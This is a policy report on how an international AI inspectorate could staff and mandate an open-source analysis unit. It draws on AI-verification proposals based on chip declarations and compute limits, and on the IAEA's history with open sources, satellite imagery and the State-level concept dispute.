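# An open-source analysis unit for an international AI inspectorate: mandate, staff, Chinese-language collection, tools and cost

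## What would an AI inspectorate need open-source analysts for?

States that agree to restrain a dangerous technology usually want a way to check on one another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does much of this checking for nuclear material, and its inspectors visit the facilities that states report to it. Artificial intelligence has no such body, but several research groups have proposed ways for states to verify an AI agreement. In the basic plan these proposals share, states report what they have, inspectors and instruments check the reports, and other information helps to catch what the reports leave out.

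Open-source information belongs mainly to that last part. The term covers anything that anyone can lawfully obtain, free or for a fee, such as company filings, scientific papers, trade statistics, local news and commercial satellite images. It is unrelated to open-source software. An AI inspectorate would be an international body that checks whether states keep an agreement on AI. Its open-source analysts would read this material and work out what it implies about a state's compliance.

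### What an agreement might limit

Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on text, images or other data. They use AI chips, which are processors built for this purpose, and for the largest models they put thousands of them together in data centres. Training needs data, algorithms and computing hardware, but only the hardware is physical and can be counted. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, therefore builds most of its analysis around chips. The other main proposals do much the same.

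The most concrete text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human ability. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (individual arithmetic operations), a level that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already passed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

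The draft also limits where chips may be kept. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the state has declared. Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters with their locations, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days.

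Other rules are possible, and many would be milder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of a duty to test new models, before wide release, for their usefulness in making weapons of mass destruction. The paper covers only "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. It argues that much of the verifier's problem is the same under any rule, because the verifier must still establish which models, data and code were really in use.

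### Correctness and completeness

Verification in these proposals starts from a declaration, a formal report on relevant sites, chips or activities, which can then be checked in several ways. Inspectors can enter a declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think states could adopt this approach immediately if they granted access. Devices on or near the chips could record what the chips do, but engineers have not yet built versions that rival states would trust. States can also compare the declaration with their own intelligence, and analysts can compare it with the public record.

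Baker and colleagues want verifiers to check that declarations are both correct, meaning that what they contain is true, and complete, meaning that they include everything the state had to report. Suppose a state declares two data centres with 20,000 AI chips in each. If inspectors count 26,000 in the second one, the declaration is incorrect. If they count 20,000 in both, the declaration is correct, but it is still incomplete if the state has another 15,000 chips in a third building that it never declared. Inspectors would not find those chips by recounting the ones at the declared sites. If those chips were H100s running at full speed, they would reach the draft treaty's banned level of training in about nineteen hours.

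Evidence from outside the declaration has to point to that third building, such as a planning notice for an oddly large electricity substation or a contractor advertising a cooling job. Analysts can also compare the declaration with sales and trade records. If those records show 55,000 chips going to this state, which has declared 40,000, analysts know that 15,000 are unaccounted for, but not where they are. Harack and colleagues stress that because the supply of chips is finite, the more of it a state accounts for, the smaller any hidden programme can be.

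Such a sum has a wide margin of error, though. Secret production or smuggling would make it inaccurate, and Scher and colleagues think smuggling has already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Completeness is the harder half partly because a state can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but would need a great deal of indirect evidence to show that it has no hidden hall or team. Even then, a suspicious rival could imagine one more place to look. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. They write that verifiers cope with it by basing their work on declared sites while running parallel efforts to catch omissions.

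Those parallel efforts deserve more than leftover attention because, as Baker and colleagues reason, a rational violator will take the route where detection is least likely, which makes the whole system roughly as good as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation at a declared site and a 20 per cent chance of finding an undeclared site (invented figures), the violator would use an undeclared site and face about a 20 per cent chance of being caught, however good the instruments at declared sites were.

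Public information helps less with the other questions. It can help check a declaration's correctness, since an annual report may contradict a declared chip count. But computing hardware is general-purpose, and as Harack and colleagues point out, even good knowledge of a data centre's size and equipment does not show what the chips are calculating. Public information cannot fully establish completeness either, since a state might declare a site honestly and then run an unreported training job there. To detect that job, the inspectorate would need access to the machines. The analysts mainly help search for undeclared sites and chips.

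### How much the proposals expect of public information

Baker and colleagues expect fairly little from open-source information. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which might in principle verify compliance by itself: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They put open-source information and satellite images among fifteen supplementary mechanisms, which are either very limited in scope or clearly possible for a state to get round even when the verifier does everything well. They say that news reports and social media posts might reveal a hidden construction site, and that a forbidden model might leave traces in a country's economy, science or armed forces. Those traces could appear only after the model had done harm.

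This seems right as a judgement about proof. A state with good security can keep a building out of the newspapers, so an empty search result is weak evidence of innocence. But a lead doesn't have to be proof. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors looking for hidden clusters first need a suspect site, and they name open-source information and satellite images as ways to find one. They also observe that hiding has drawbacks. A government might put a data centre under water to escape satellites, but few companies know how to build one, and each company it hires adds people who might reveal it.

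Good leads would be even more valuable under the draft treaty, because Article X limits inspectors to twenty "challenge inspections" (visits to suspected sites on 24 hours' notice) a year in any one country. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and AI accounts for less than a fifth of the industry's electricity use. The inspectorate would have to choose which sites to visit, and acting on a false lead would use up one of that country's twenty inspections.

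National intelligence agencies could also supply leads, often better ones. But states face what Harack and colleagues call a "disclosure dilemma": a state that has learned of a violation through a spy or an intercepted message may keep quiet, because the evidence would expose how the state got it. A company filing or a commercial image carries no such risk, so an inspectorate can show it to every member and let them check it.

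Public evidence matters under the draft treaty because each challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council that at first consists of the United States and China. One of the two would often be judging evidence supplied by the other. Public evidence can't override a veto by the suspected state, but it makes the veto harder to explain.

A more serious objection is that some sites may be too small to find, because developers can increasingly split one training run across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart consider a state that replaces one data centre of 100,000 H100s with twenty of 5,000 each. Even if the split added 30 per cent to the cost, a government set on cheating could afford it. Each small site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would be enough to reveal it. They conclude that verifiers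 should prioritise tracking chips from the factory onwards over looking for buildings, though in practice they would do both. Chips are easier to track because fewer than twenty plants make them.

Scher and colleagues reach a compatible result when they rate international verification methods by cluster size. They calculate training time assuming that the chips run at full speed.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP | Target for locating clusters | Satellite and aerial images | Supply-chain tracking |
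|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Not rated useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not rated useful | Very useful |

Large clusters, which could be used to break the rules within hours or days, are visible in overhead images. Small ones have to be traced through records, so an open-source team that only looked at images would miss the sites that a careful violator would build. Much of the data for supply-chain tracking is confidential, such as the sales records of chip makers and server companies, and an inspectorate would need treaty rights to see it. Open-source analysts could use public filings, tenders and customs data to check those records and fill some of the gaps.

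### Who would do the work

None of these four proposals describes an open-source unit that a government could set up and pay for. Baker and colleagues say that institution design is not their focus. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution is desirable, and their discussion of outside monitoring mainly covers state-run satellites and intelligence services. Scher and Thiergart aim to survey mechanisms.

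The draft treaty goes furthest. It creates a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General, with seven divisions, including one for "Information Consolidation". This division would receive the states' declarations and whatever their intelligence services chose to share, maintain channels for whistleblowers, and supply analysis that could lead the Executive Council to propose a challenge inspection. These tasks are close to those of an open-source unit, and an analyst would probably work there. But the articles that set up the division and define its tasks mainly describe it as receiving what others have gathered, and they don't direct it to search public sources. Scher and colleagues name open-source intelligence among the ways to locate chips, but in a sentence about the efforts of national intelligence and police agencies, and their table of methods has no separate line for it.

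The only funding rule is that members of the Executive Council pay assessed contributions, which are compulsory shares on a scale that the Council sets. The article does not specify an amount or a number of staff. It also does not mention languages, although a body that verifies an agreement between the United States and China would have to read a great deal of Chinese.

The omission might not matter to the United States and China, which both have capable intelligence communities. The draft has each run an independent verification effort, and obliges the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both. But other members would depend on what the two governments decided to reveal, and the body's own staff would have little with which to test a tip from one power about the other. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA faces a version of this problem, since it has often learned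 of violations from national agencies. They also warn that an international agency allowed to spy would create new risks for its members. That leaves public sources as the body's only independent way to learn about activity beyond the declared sites.

### What exists in December 2026

No international body is known to have the power to inspect AI data centres or require declarations of chips. Two initiatives from 2026 point towards international institutions for AI, but neither has produced an inspectorate so far.

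The first is the World AI Cooperation Organization. In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Xinhua's longer Chinese report, *成立世界人工智能合作组织协定签署仪式在上海举行* (冯 and 唐, 2026), lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China. According to 冯 and 唐, the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. Their summary mentions neither declarations nor inspections. It may not cover every article of the treaty, but nothing in the stated aims suggests a verification body.

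The second is British and at an earlier stage. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain intends to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. "Independent checks" might one day mean international inspectors, or might mean audits by national institutes. For now the compact is a negotiating aim and gives nobody the right to inspect anything.

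## How did the IAEA build its open-source and satellite imagery teams?

The IAEA had existed for forty years before it set up a full centre for open-source analysis. For most of that time its inspectors worked much like bank auditors, a comparison the IAEA makes in its booklet *Staying Ahead of the Game* (2007). A country without nuclear weapons usually signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all its nuclear material under IAEA checks, and then reports how much it keeps at each facility. Inspectors compared those reports with the facility's own books, counted and measured the material, and left cameras and seals in place between visits. The agency drew its conclusions one facility at a time, so it had little reason to use open sources such as newspapers.

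### What Iraq changed

After the Gulf War of 1991, it emerged that IAEA inspectors had missed a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. For about a decade, Iraq had carried out secret research, construction and production of nuclear material alongside the work it declared. Jacques Baute, then head of the agency's information division, described this in the *Journal of Nuclear Materials Management*'s *Special Issue on Open Source and Geospatial Information Analysis* (2018). According to the IAEA booklet, the secret programme centred on the same site that inspectors visited routinely, and safeguards had worked well for declared material but lacked the means to detect anything else.

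The IAEA's Board of Governors, which consists of member states, responded quickly by affirming in February 1992 that comprehensive agreements cover all the material a state has to declare, whether or not the state declares it. The agency therefore had a duty to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. Because the Board was interpreting agreements already in force, no state had to sign anything new. The duty soon proved hard to carry out in North Korea. Inspectors found inconsistencies in the country's declarations, the Board called for access to the places that might explain them, and North Korea refused.

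The agency also asked what it could have known about Iraq. Baute writes that if the IAEA had been collecting public information in the 1980s, it could have picked up several signs of the undeclared work. In 1992 the Director General's standing advisory group on safeguards discussed using information from the press, and the agency set up an open-source team soon afterwards.

In September 2000, participants in a workshop at IAEA headquarters examined the idea more carefully by comparing what inspectors had by then established about Iraq's programme with what public sources had contained before the war began on 17 January 1991. According to Baute, the exercise showed both the power of open sources and their limits, such as doubts about credibility. The test also favoured open sources, because participants already knew what inspectors had found. An analyst in 1989 would have had to pick out the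 same reports from a much larger number, without knowing which were true.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's wider review of its methods, Programme 93+2, led to two groups of measures. The agency could adopt the first group from 1995 under its existing authority. These measures included more unannounced inspections, swipe samples that can reveal microscopic traces of nuclear material, and closer evaluation of a wide range of open sources. The IAEA therefore did not need a new treaty to read public information, and it had already begun to do so.

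The IAEA did need new legal authority for wider access. A special committee of its Board negotiated the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. Each state adopts it through its own agreement with the agency. A state with an Additional Protocol must report on every part of its nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste. It must also report nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors gain short-notice access, which the IAEA calls "complementary access", to all buildings on a nuclear site and to some places beyond it.

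The Protocol made open-source analysts much more useful, because it gave them more declarations to check and let inspectors visit sites when a declaration looked wrong. Inspectors can't verify a research plan or a factory's export record by measuring it, as they can with uranium. *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration in the IAEA Department of Safeguards* (Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, 2009) points out that checking some of the new declarations depends largely on public information. Examples include declarations about research without nuclear material, equipment manufacture, trade and plans for future facilities.

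States can decline the Additional Protocol, however. According to the IAEA's summary for 2023, 142 of the 190 states with safeguards agreements had the Protocol in force. More than thirty years after the Board's decision on completeness, the agency found that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 74 states, fewer than half of the total. For another 107, it could say this only of the material they had declared, either because they had no Additional Protocol or because it had not finished evaluating them.

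### An open-source centre among the accountants

The agency created its centre in 1997, in parallel with the Protocol, and put it in the division that processed nuclear accounting data and maintained the safeguards department's computers. According to Barletta and colleagues, the division acquired software, built databases, retrained some of its staff and hired others with different analytical skills. The division later took the name Division of Safeguards Information Management.

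The division suited the work in one respect, because it already handled states' declarations, and open-source analysts need those to compare with news reports. In other respects the work was unfamiliar. Accounting data arrive in agreed formats, whereas public information comes in many languages and varies widely in reliability, and much of it is irrelevant. Ten years later, the IAEA still described finding and evaluating such material as a major work in progress.

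The centre mainly supported State evaluation, a process the agency introduced in the 1990s. It is a regular review, typically annual, of everything the IAEA knows about one state. The information comes from the state itself, from inspections, and from open and other sources. The method is based on the premise that a nuclear programme normally leaves detectable signs, because it needs particular equipment, materials and infrastructure, and uses nuclear material in predictable ways. Evaluators first check whether the state's declarations agree with one another. They then compare the declarations point by point with the other information, follow up any inconsistencies, and record the result in an internal report. A senior committee reviews the report and decides what the agency will conclude about the state that year.

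The open-source analysts' regular contribution was the State file, a compilation ranging from background on a country's politics, economy and laws to technical material on its nuclear work. In 2009 they were preparing more than 100 a year. They also monitored the news. Software filtered thousands of items a day, analysts reviewed hundreds, and the most relevant went out in a daily e-mail newsletter and into a searchable database.

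Suppose a state declares one research reactor and no uranium enrichment work. Its State file contains three papers by local engineers on fast-spinning rotors, a part of enrichment centrifuges, and a trade record for a suitable kind of steel. The rotors and steel have other uses, so this evidence doesn't prove that the state is working on enrichment. But it gives the evaluators a reason to ask the state for an explanation and, if it has an Additional Protocol, to request access to the engineers' laboratory. If inspectors take swipe samples there, the results go into the next evaluation.

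States with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of the usual reports and inspections. Baute writes that for these states, open sources, including satellite images, become the IAEA's main tool, together with information from other states. The IAEA counted 100 such states in 2023, more than half of those with safeguards agreements.

### Why the IAEA analyses images itself

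The IAEA also learned to use aerial and satellite images through its work in Iraq. The Security Council's resolution on Iraq's disarmament gave inspectors unusual powers, and the United Nations received photographs from high-altitude U-2 planes. Baute, who worked on the Iraq inspections, calls such images essential for preparing a first visit to a site. For most of the 1990s, commercial satellite images were too coarse to assess a site's buildings, so they could not replace the U-2 photographs. The first commercial images with a resolution better than one metre became available at the end of 1999. The IAEA's Iraq team started using them, and the Department of Safeguards soon did the same for other countries.

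The department asked national governments, some of which had decades of experience interpreting satellite images, to help it learn to do the work itself. Several member states run support programmes, through which they give the IAEA money, experts or services for safeguards. Studies by the American, German, Canadian and British programmes established that suitable images were on the market and that analysts could use them to detect undeclared facilities and changes at declared ones. The IAEA decided to build its own capability on the basis of such studies, and its Satellite Imagery Analysis Unit began work in 2001. *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*, from the United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory (UKNNL), gives this account.

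Such a unit can start with an analyst supplied from outside. Before the IAEA had trained its own image interpreters, the British programme supplied an analyst experienced in interpreting images of nuclear facilities. From 2003 the programme helped pay for images and equipment, and it provided more analysts under separate arrangements.

The unit was meant partly to make the IAEA more independent of governments, according to *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, a 2016 publication of the European Union's Joint Research Centre. A government that hands over a finished interpretation may have left something out, and the IAEA would have trouble noticing. With its own analysts and commercial images, the IAEA can check the government's claim and look at places that no government has mentioned. The independence was only partial, because governments were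 lending the analysts and helping to buy the images.

Much of the unit's work was more routine than searching for secret plants. Under an Additional Protocol, states provide maps of their nuclear sites. The IAEA booklet shows one of these maps laid over a satellite image, with buildings missing from the map marked in a separate colour. Images also help inspectors plan visits, and sometimes make a visit unnecessary.

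The IAEA added a third kind of analysis, of trade, after another surprise in 2003, when Libya told the agency that it had done nuclear weapons research and had bought technology through a covert supply network. The agency's analysts had been studying countries one at a time, but a state that can buy parts abroad may need much less industry at home. In 2004 the IAEA created a unit for nuclear trade analysis. Baute recalls that this was quite easy because the department could take over a group from the Iraq team that had already reviewed every contract in the UN's Oil-for-Food programme.

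### How far the teams have grown

The only regular public measure of the imagery work is the number of images the IAEA acquires, which has not grown steadily. The agency acquired 1,951 commercial satellite images in 2019. It reports 1,264 for 2020, about a third fewer, and 1,768 for 2023, the latest figure available. The 2023 figure is about five images a day, or slightly more than one a year for each of the 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations on the agency's list, though some sites will get many images and others none.

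Image counts are a poor guide to the amount of analysis, though, because one image may need only a glance and another several days. Image counts also rise in emergencies, as they did after the earthquake in Japan on 11 March 2011. *Completing the picture* (Quevenco, 2016) reports that the agency began collecting images of Japanese nuclear sites that afternoon. By the end of May it had 157, 130 of them donated through a crisis service. Analysts used the images to identify damage at several sites and to support the IAEA's emergency centre.

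No current headcount for the IAEA's open-source, imagery or trade teams appears to be public, so anyone sizing an AI unit from the IAEA's example has to work from older plans or estimates. The whole safeguards department had 875 staff in 2020 and 848 in 2023, while its regular budget rose from €145 million to €162 million. Around 275 of the department's staff were inspectors, according to an IAEA brochure with data for 2018, so most of its staff do other work.

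By 2016 the agency's spokeswoman on satellite imagery headed a State Infrastructure Analysis Section, which suggests that the work had moved beyond the original unit. By 2018, according to Baute, open sources including satellite images made up the overwhelming majority of the "other" information in State evaluation, meaning information from neither the state under review nor the agency's own inspections.

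### The part that governments pay for voluntarily

The IAEA built most of this with very little new money of its own. Its regular budget, which all members must pay into, did not grow after inflation in the fifteen years before September 2003, the period in which the agency set up both the open-source centre and the imagery unit. Member states then agreed to raise the safeguards budget by 12.4 per cent, with further increases to follow, but the IAEA booklet still calls it a shoestring budget.

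Baute explains that the agency spends its own money mainly on its legal obligations, such as inspections, and that much of the progress in open-source and image analysis would not have happened without outside help from support programmes. There are now 24 of these programmes, which belong to 23 states and the European Commission. The United States, China and Russia each have one.

Every two years the safeguards department publishes a programme of about 25 plans, which contain more than 300 tasks. It does some of the tasks itself and sends proposals for others to the support programmes. In Britain, according to UKNNL, officials assess each proposal against the country's abilities and priorities, then accept or decline it. If they accept, they arrange for a laboratory, company or other contractor to do the work. A support programme can also send a cost-free expert, a specialist who works at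 the agency while a member state pays.

From April 2021 to March 2024, the British programme contributed more than £5 million in money, services and staff to over 35 tasks, including laboratory analysis and training as well as open-source work. The contribution included three cost-free expert positions, two regional centres that collect public information for the IAEA, and a yearly payment towards satellite images or open-source collection. For the department as a whole, the IAEA reports €28 million in extrabudgetary funds for 2023, about 15 per cent of the department's combined regular and extrabudgetary funding.

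This arrangement has helped the agency to try new methods without persuading every member to pay. It can also bring rivals together. Experts from 13 support programmes, including those of the United States, China and Russia, helped the agency to estimate how long a state would need to develop various undeclared nuclear facilities, according to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020). An AI inspectorate would need similar estimates, for example of how quickly a state could equip a hidden data centre, and they would be more credible if both the United States and China had helped to produce them.

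The drawback is that donors may refuse or stop giving. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (January 2026) says that improvements to the department's capabilities increasingly depend on voluntary support, and calls sustained, predictable help "imperative". The department wants some donors to commit to particular areas over time, and is exploring a fund that could accept contributions from private companies. An AI inspectorate would have to be warier of such a fund, because the obvious donors would be the companies whose data centres it had to check.

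The same document lists 17 top priorities for outside support. Two of these are better tools for advanced analysis, including AI, and the ability to use new types of satellite data. The satellite priority covers radar, which can form an image at night or through cloud; thermal sensors, which record heat; and multispectral and hyperspectral sensors, which divide light into several or very many bands and can help analysts tell materials apart. At a lower priority, the department also wants help with processing many languages, detecting changes in large volumes of data, and tracking nuclear trade.

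The IAEA's interest in new sensors goes back at least to 2016, when Quevenco mentioned radar and infrared as promising additions. In 2018 Baute wrote that the agency had recently begun to use radar images and expected more progress. In 2026 it is still looking for outsiders to help process them. An agency can evidently have access to a new kind of data long before it has the people and routines to use it, and voluntary funding probably doesn't speed this up.

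### When images changed what the agency did

Iran is the best-documented recent case. After the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In a September report, the IAEA (2025) said that since 13 June it had received no accounting reports and had entered no safeguarded facility except the Bushehr power plant. It was following developments at the other facilities through commercial satellite images and open sources.

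The agency then used these observations in its formal exchanges with Iran. On 6 February 2026, according to a later IAEA report (2026), it told Iran that images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The same day, it asked to visit an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors had been due to check in June 2025.

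The public therefore knows what the analysts saw and when the agency raised it, but not what the vehicles were doing. The agency also observed activity at the Natanz and Fordow enrichment sites, as PBS reported in *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment* (2026). Without access, it could not establish whether enrichment had stopped. The IAEA used a commercial image to put a specific question to Iran, but it would have needed an inspector to answer it.

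North Korea is an older example. Inspectors cannot work there, so analysts monitor the Yongbyon nuclear site using satellite images. Quevenco writes that the agency uses these images to keep a detailed monitoring and verification plan up to date in case inspectors return.

In both countries the analysts were watching sites that the agency already knew about. Neither case shows them discovering a hidden facility, the task an AI inspectorate would most want help with. Libya is not encouraging, since the IAEA learned of that programme when Libya disclosed it, some six years after the open-source centre opened. The teams may have had successes that outsiders can't see, because State evaluation reports are internal and the agency releases only parts of its annual safeguards report. The public record is much better evidence that these teams can monitor known sites and direct inspectors than that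 they can find secret sites on their own.

### What an AI inspectorate would share, and what it would lack

An AI inspectorate could borrow the central idea of State evaluation, since a large computing programme also leaves traces that inspectors can compare with a declaration. Like the IAEA, it might have many members with very little to declare, and it would use public information for much of its checking of those members.

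An AI inspectorate would find some of this work easier now. The IAEA had to wait until the end of 1999 for commercial satellite images sharp enough to be useful, and it built its first collections in the early years of the web. A new body could buy good images from its first day. It could also ask for cost-free experts from governments that already know how to lend them, although the people who run nuclear support programmes would not necessarily know much about data centres.

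When the IAEA hired its first open-source analysts, it already had decades of declarations, an inspectorate and a division with computers. An AI body would have to build up all of these while setting up its open-source unit, and in the first months its analysts might have no declarations to compare their findings with.

An AI inspectorate would also lack an equivalent of Iraq, where the discovery of a hidden nuclear programme persuaded governments to accept much more intrusive checks. The inspections that followed gave the IAEA experienced staff, a ready-made trade team and a known case against which to test public sources. Governments might accept similar powers for an AI inspectorate without such a shock, but the nuclear precedent gives little reason to count on it. AI inspectors also couldn't confirm a lead by swiping surfaces for particles, because a training run leaves none.

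The largest difference between the IAEA and an AI inspectorate may be how much time they have to prepare. The IAEA started its imagery unit ten years after the discovery in Iraq, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require verifiers to be at work within months. Better technology would remove some of the IAEA's delays, but recruiting analysts, agreeing on procedures and winning the trust of rival governments would still take time. An AI inspectorate that waited for a crisis to begin this work would probably be too late.

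## What should the unit's mandate allow and forbid?

The IAEA began reading public information under powers it already had, so it never had to negotiate a mandate for its open-source team. Some member states objected about twenty years later. An AI inspectorate would start without such powers, so its founders would have to write down what the unit may look for, how it may collect information and who may see the results. Governments would read those rules closely, because the unit would study their companies, power grids and scientists, even in places inspectors had no right to visit.

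### Five tasks, from narrow to wide

| Task | What the unit would produce | Who would receive it | What a state could object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking declarations | A list of points on which a declaration and public records disagree | The staff who evaluate that state, then the state itself | The public record is wrong, or concerns something it did not have to declare |
| Preparing inspections | A file on one site, with images, owners, building history and questions to ask | The inspection team | The file covers buildings that inspectors may not enter |
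| Searching for undeclared sites | Ranked leads, each with its evidence and innocent explanations | The evaluators, and the head of the inspectorate if a lead might justify a visit | The unit is spying on the whole economy, or on some countries more than others |
| Early warning | A notice that a state may soon be able to break a limit | The head of the inspectorate and the governing council | The activity is still legal, and the unit is guessing at motives |
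| Public reporting | Published findings and images | Everyone | The unit accuses states before they can answer, and helps anyone planning an attack |

Checking declarations and preparing inspections both start from something the state has reported. The IAEA routinely does this kind of work. For example, it asks a state for clarification if a scientific paper describes work with nuclear material that does not appear in the state's inventory.

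A search for undeclared sites has no such starting point, so analysts need another way to decide where to look. The IAEA uses "acquisition path analysis", described in *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). Its staff list every technically plausible way for a state to obtain material for a weapon, then work out what could reveal each one. A state with only a reactor might extract plutonium from the spent fuel at a hidden plant, so the IAEA would look for signs of that work in the state's research. An AI unit could do the same for a hidden cluster, whose chips a state might divert from a declared data centre or buy through a foreign shell company.

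The IAEA says that this analysis involves no judgement about what a state intends, and early warning would need to avoid such judgements too. Analysts could report that a company will have enough chips by March to pass the agreed limit within a week, but they would have little basis for saying whether its government wants to.

Public reporting carries the most risk. In 2013 North Korea tried to conceal a cooling line at its Yongbyon reactor after Western media used satellite images to report that the line was active. Puccioni and Ashdown's *Raising standards* cites this as a case where publication may have made a site harder to monitor. States may also fear that publication will expose their sites to attack. Iran has argued that an attack on its Tehran Research Reactor hit only a laboratory that the IAEA had helped to equip, although NIAC's *Iran Formally Ends Cairo Agreement After IAEA Resolution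 Presses Iran for Transparency* notes that Israel could have learned about the room from informants or hacking. A published map of a country's data centres would draw the same complaint. The unit could still show its evidence to member states, so that they could check it without it becoming public.

### How the IAEA words its authority

The IAEA's authority to use public information follows from its duty to verify. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the agency has the "right and obligation to ensure ..." to all nuclear material in peaceful activities, solely to verify that the state does not divert any to weapons. The standard agreement contains few procedures for checking that a declaration is complete (Mayhew 2021, *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*). The agency filled that gap through practice, and its member states accepted this. In 2001 the General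 Conference, which includes all member states, welcomed safeguards conclusions that rested partly on "all other information available to the Agency".

The IAEA now uses the term "safeguards relevant information", which its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) defines as information that is relevant to implementing safeguards and contributes to soundly based conclusions. This nearly circular definition limits the purpose for which the agency may use information, but not its source or how it was obtained. A patent, a spy agency's tip and a letter from a private citizen could all count, as what the IAEA calls "other relevant information".

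Such broad wording meant that the IAEA did not need a new agreement to use commercial satellite images when they came on the market. But it also gave suspicious governments a reason to worry.

### The dispute over the State-level concept

Under its State-level concept, the IAEA plans safeguards around a country's nuclear activities as a whole. Previously, inspectors worked from a checklist for each type of facility, so similar reactors received similar inspections wherever they were. Under the concept, the secretariat (the agency's staff) decides how much checking each country needs, using all the information it holds and six "State-specific factors", including the country's nuclear capabilities and its record of cooperation.

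The term had appeared in the agency's annual safeguards report for 2004 without causing much trouble. Mayhew, who interviewed former officials and diplomats, gives several causes for the row that began in June 2012. IAEA officials had been talking about "information-driven" safeguards, which some delegations took to mean driven by intelligence. In 2011 the Board of Governors had found Syria in breach of its obligations, based largely on American intelligence. The next annual report then described the agency's internal procedures in more detail than before, which made an old practice look new.

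There were political reasons too. *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* (Hibbs, 2014) notes that Vladimir Putin urged his ambassadors in July 2012 to defend Russian interests more vigorously. Russian diplomats in Vienna also knew that former staff of US government-affiliated laboratories had done much to shape the new approach.

The General Conference asked for an explanation, but the secretariat's first attempt, in August 2013, made matters worse. According to Mayhew, senior officials contradicted one another in front of the Board about what the basic terms meant. Some states suspected a "back door" to the Additional Protocol's powers in countries that had not accepted it. The secretariat then invited written questions from every member, held six technical meetings between January and July 2014, and answered in a document of more than 60 pages. Two months later, Grigory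 Berdennikov set out his government's remaining concerns in his *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2014).

| Objection | Secretariat's written answer, August 2014 | Russia's position, October 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| The concept gives the IAEA new powers | It adds no rights or obligations and does not reinterpret existing ones | An important assurance |
| Politics could decide how closely the IAEA checks a country | Staff use only the six factors, which are technical, and apply them consistently to all states | Some factors, such as cooperation, depend on the secretariat's opinion |
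| Tips and media reports may be false | Staff validate every item, and several levels of review follow | The secretariat should disclose where information came from and defend it before the Board |
| A state may face an accusation without a hearing | Follow-up always begins with the state concerned | States need a right to defend themselves publicly, and the Board should decide if their explanation does not satisfy the secretariat |

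Berdennikov accepted that the secretariat could use all relevant information, but said this was not a "blank check". He warned that intelligence services might use the agency to test what their own sources had told them. His demand for disclosure covered newspaper reports as well as intelligence, and exempted only the results of the agency's own inspections.

Mayhew considers the suspicion of bias unfounded. He notes that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the IAEA quickly concluded that information the United States relied on was "not authentic". Hibbs is more sympathetic to Russia and calls its questions good ones that the IAEA had to answer, but notes that Russia had supplied such information itself. Russia told the agency about weapons-related work in South Africa in the early 1990s, and in 2002 it gave evidence that Iraq had not restarted its programme.

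The secretariat kept its powers. The Board took note of the 2014 document, acknowledging it without formally approving it. The General Conference then adopted a resolution by consensus that requires the agency to consult closely with each state and get that state's agreement to the practical arrangements for measures in the field. Neither text contained the disclosure rule that Russia wanted. By the end of 2019, the agency had written individual approaches for 131 states, which held 97 per cent of the safeguarded material in countries with comprehensive agreements.

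This procedural settlement has lasted, and the IAEA reported in 2025 that the General Conference was still welcoming the 2014 clarifications ten years later. It did not end the political complaint, though, and in November 2026 Russia's envoy Mikhail Ulyanov again accused the agency of becoming less impartial in its dealings with countries like Iran, according to *IAEA's politicized use of safeguards undermines its impartiality* (2026) from Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV.

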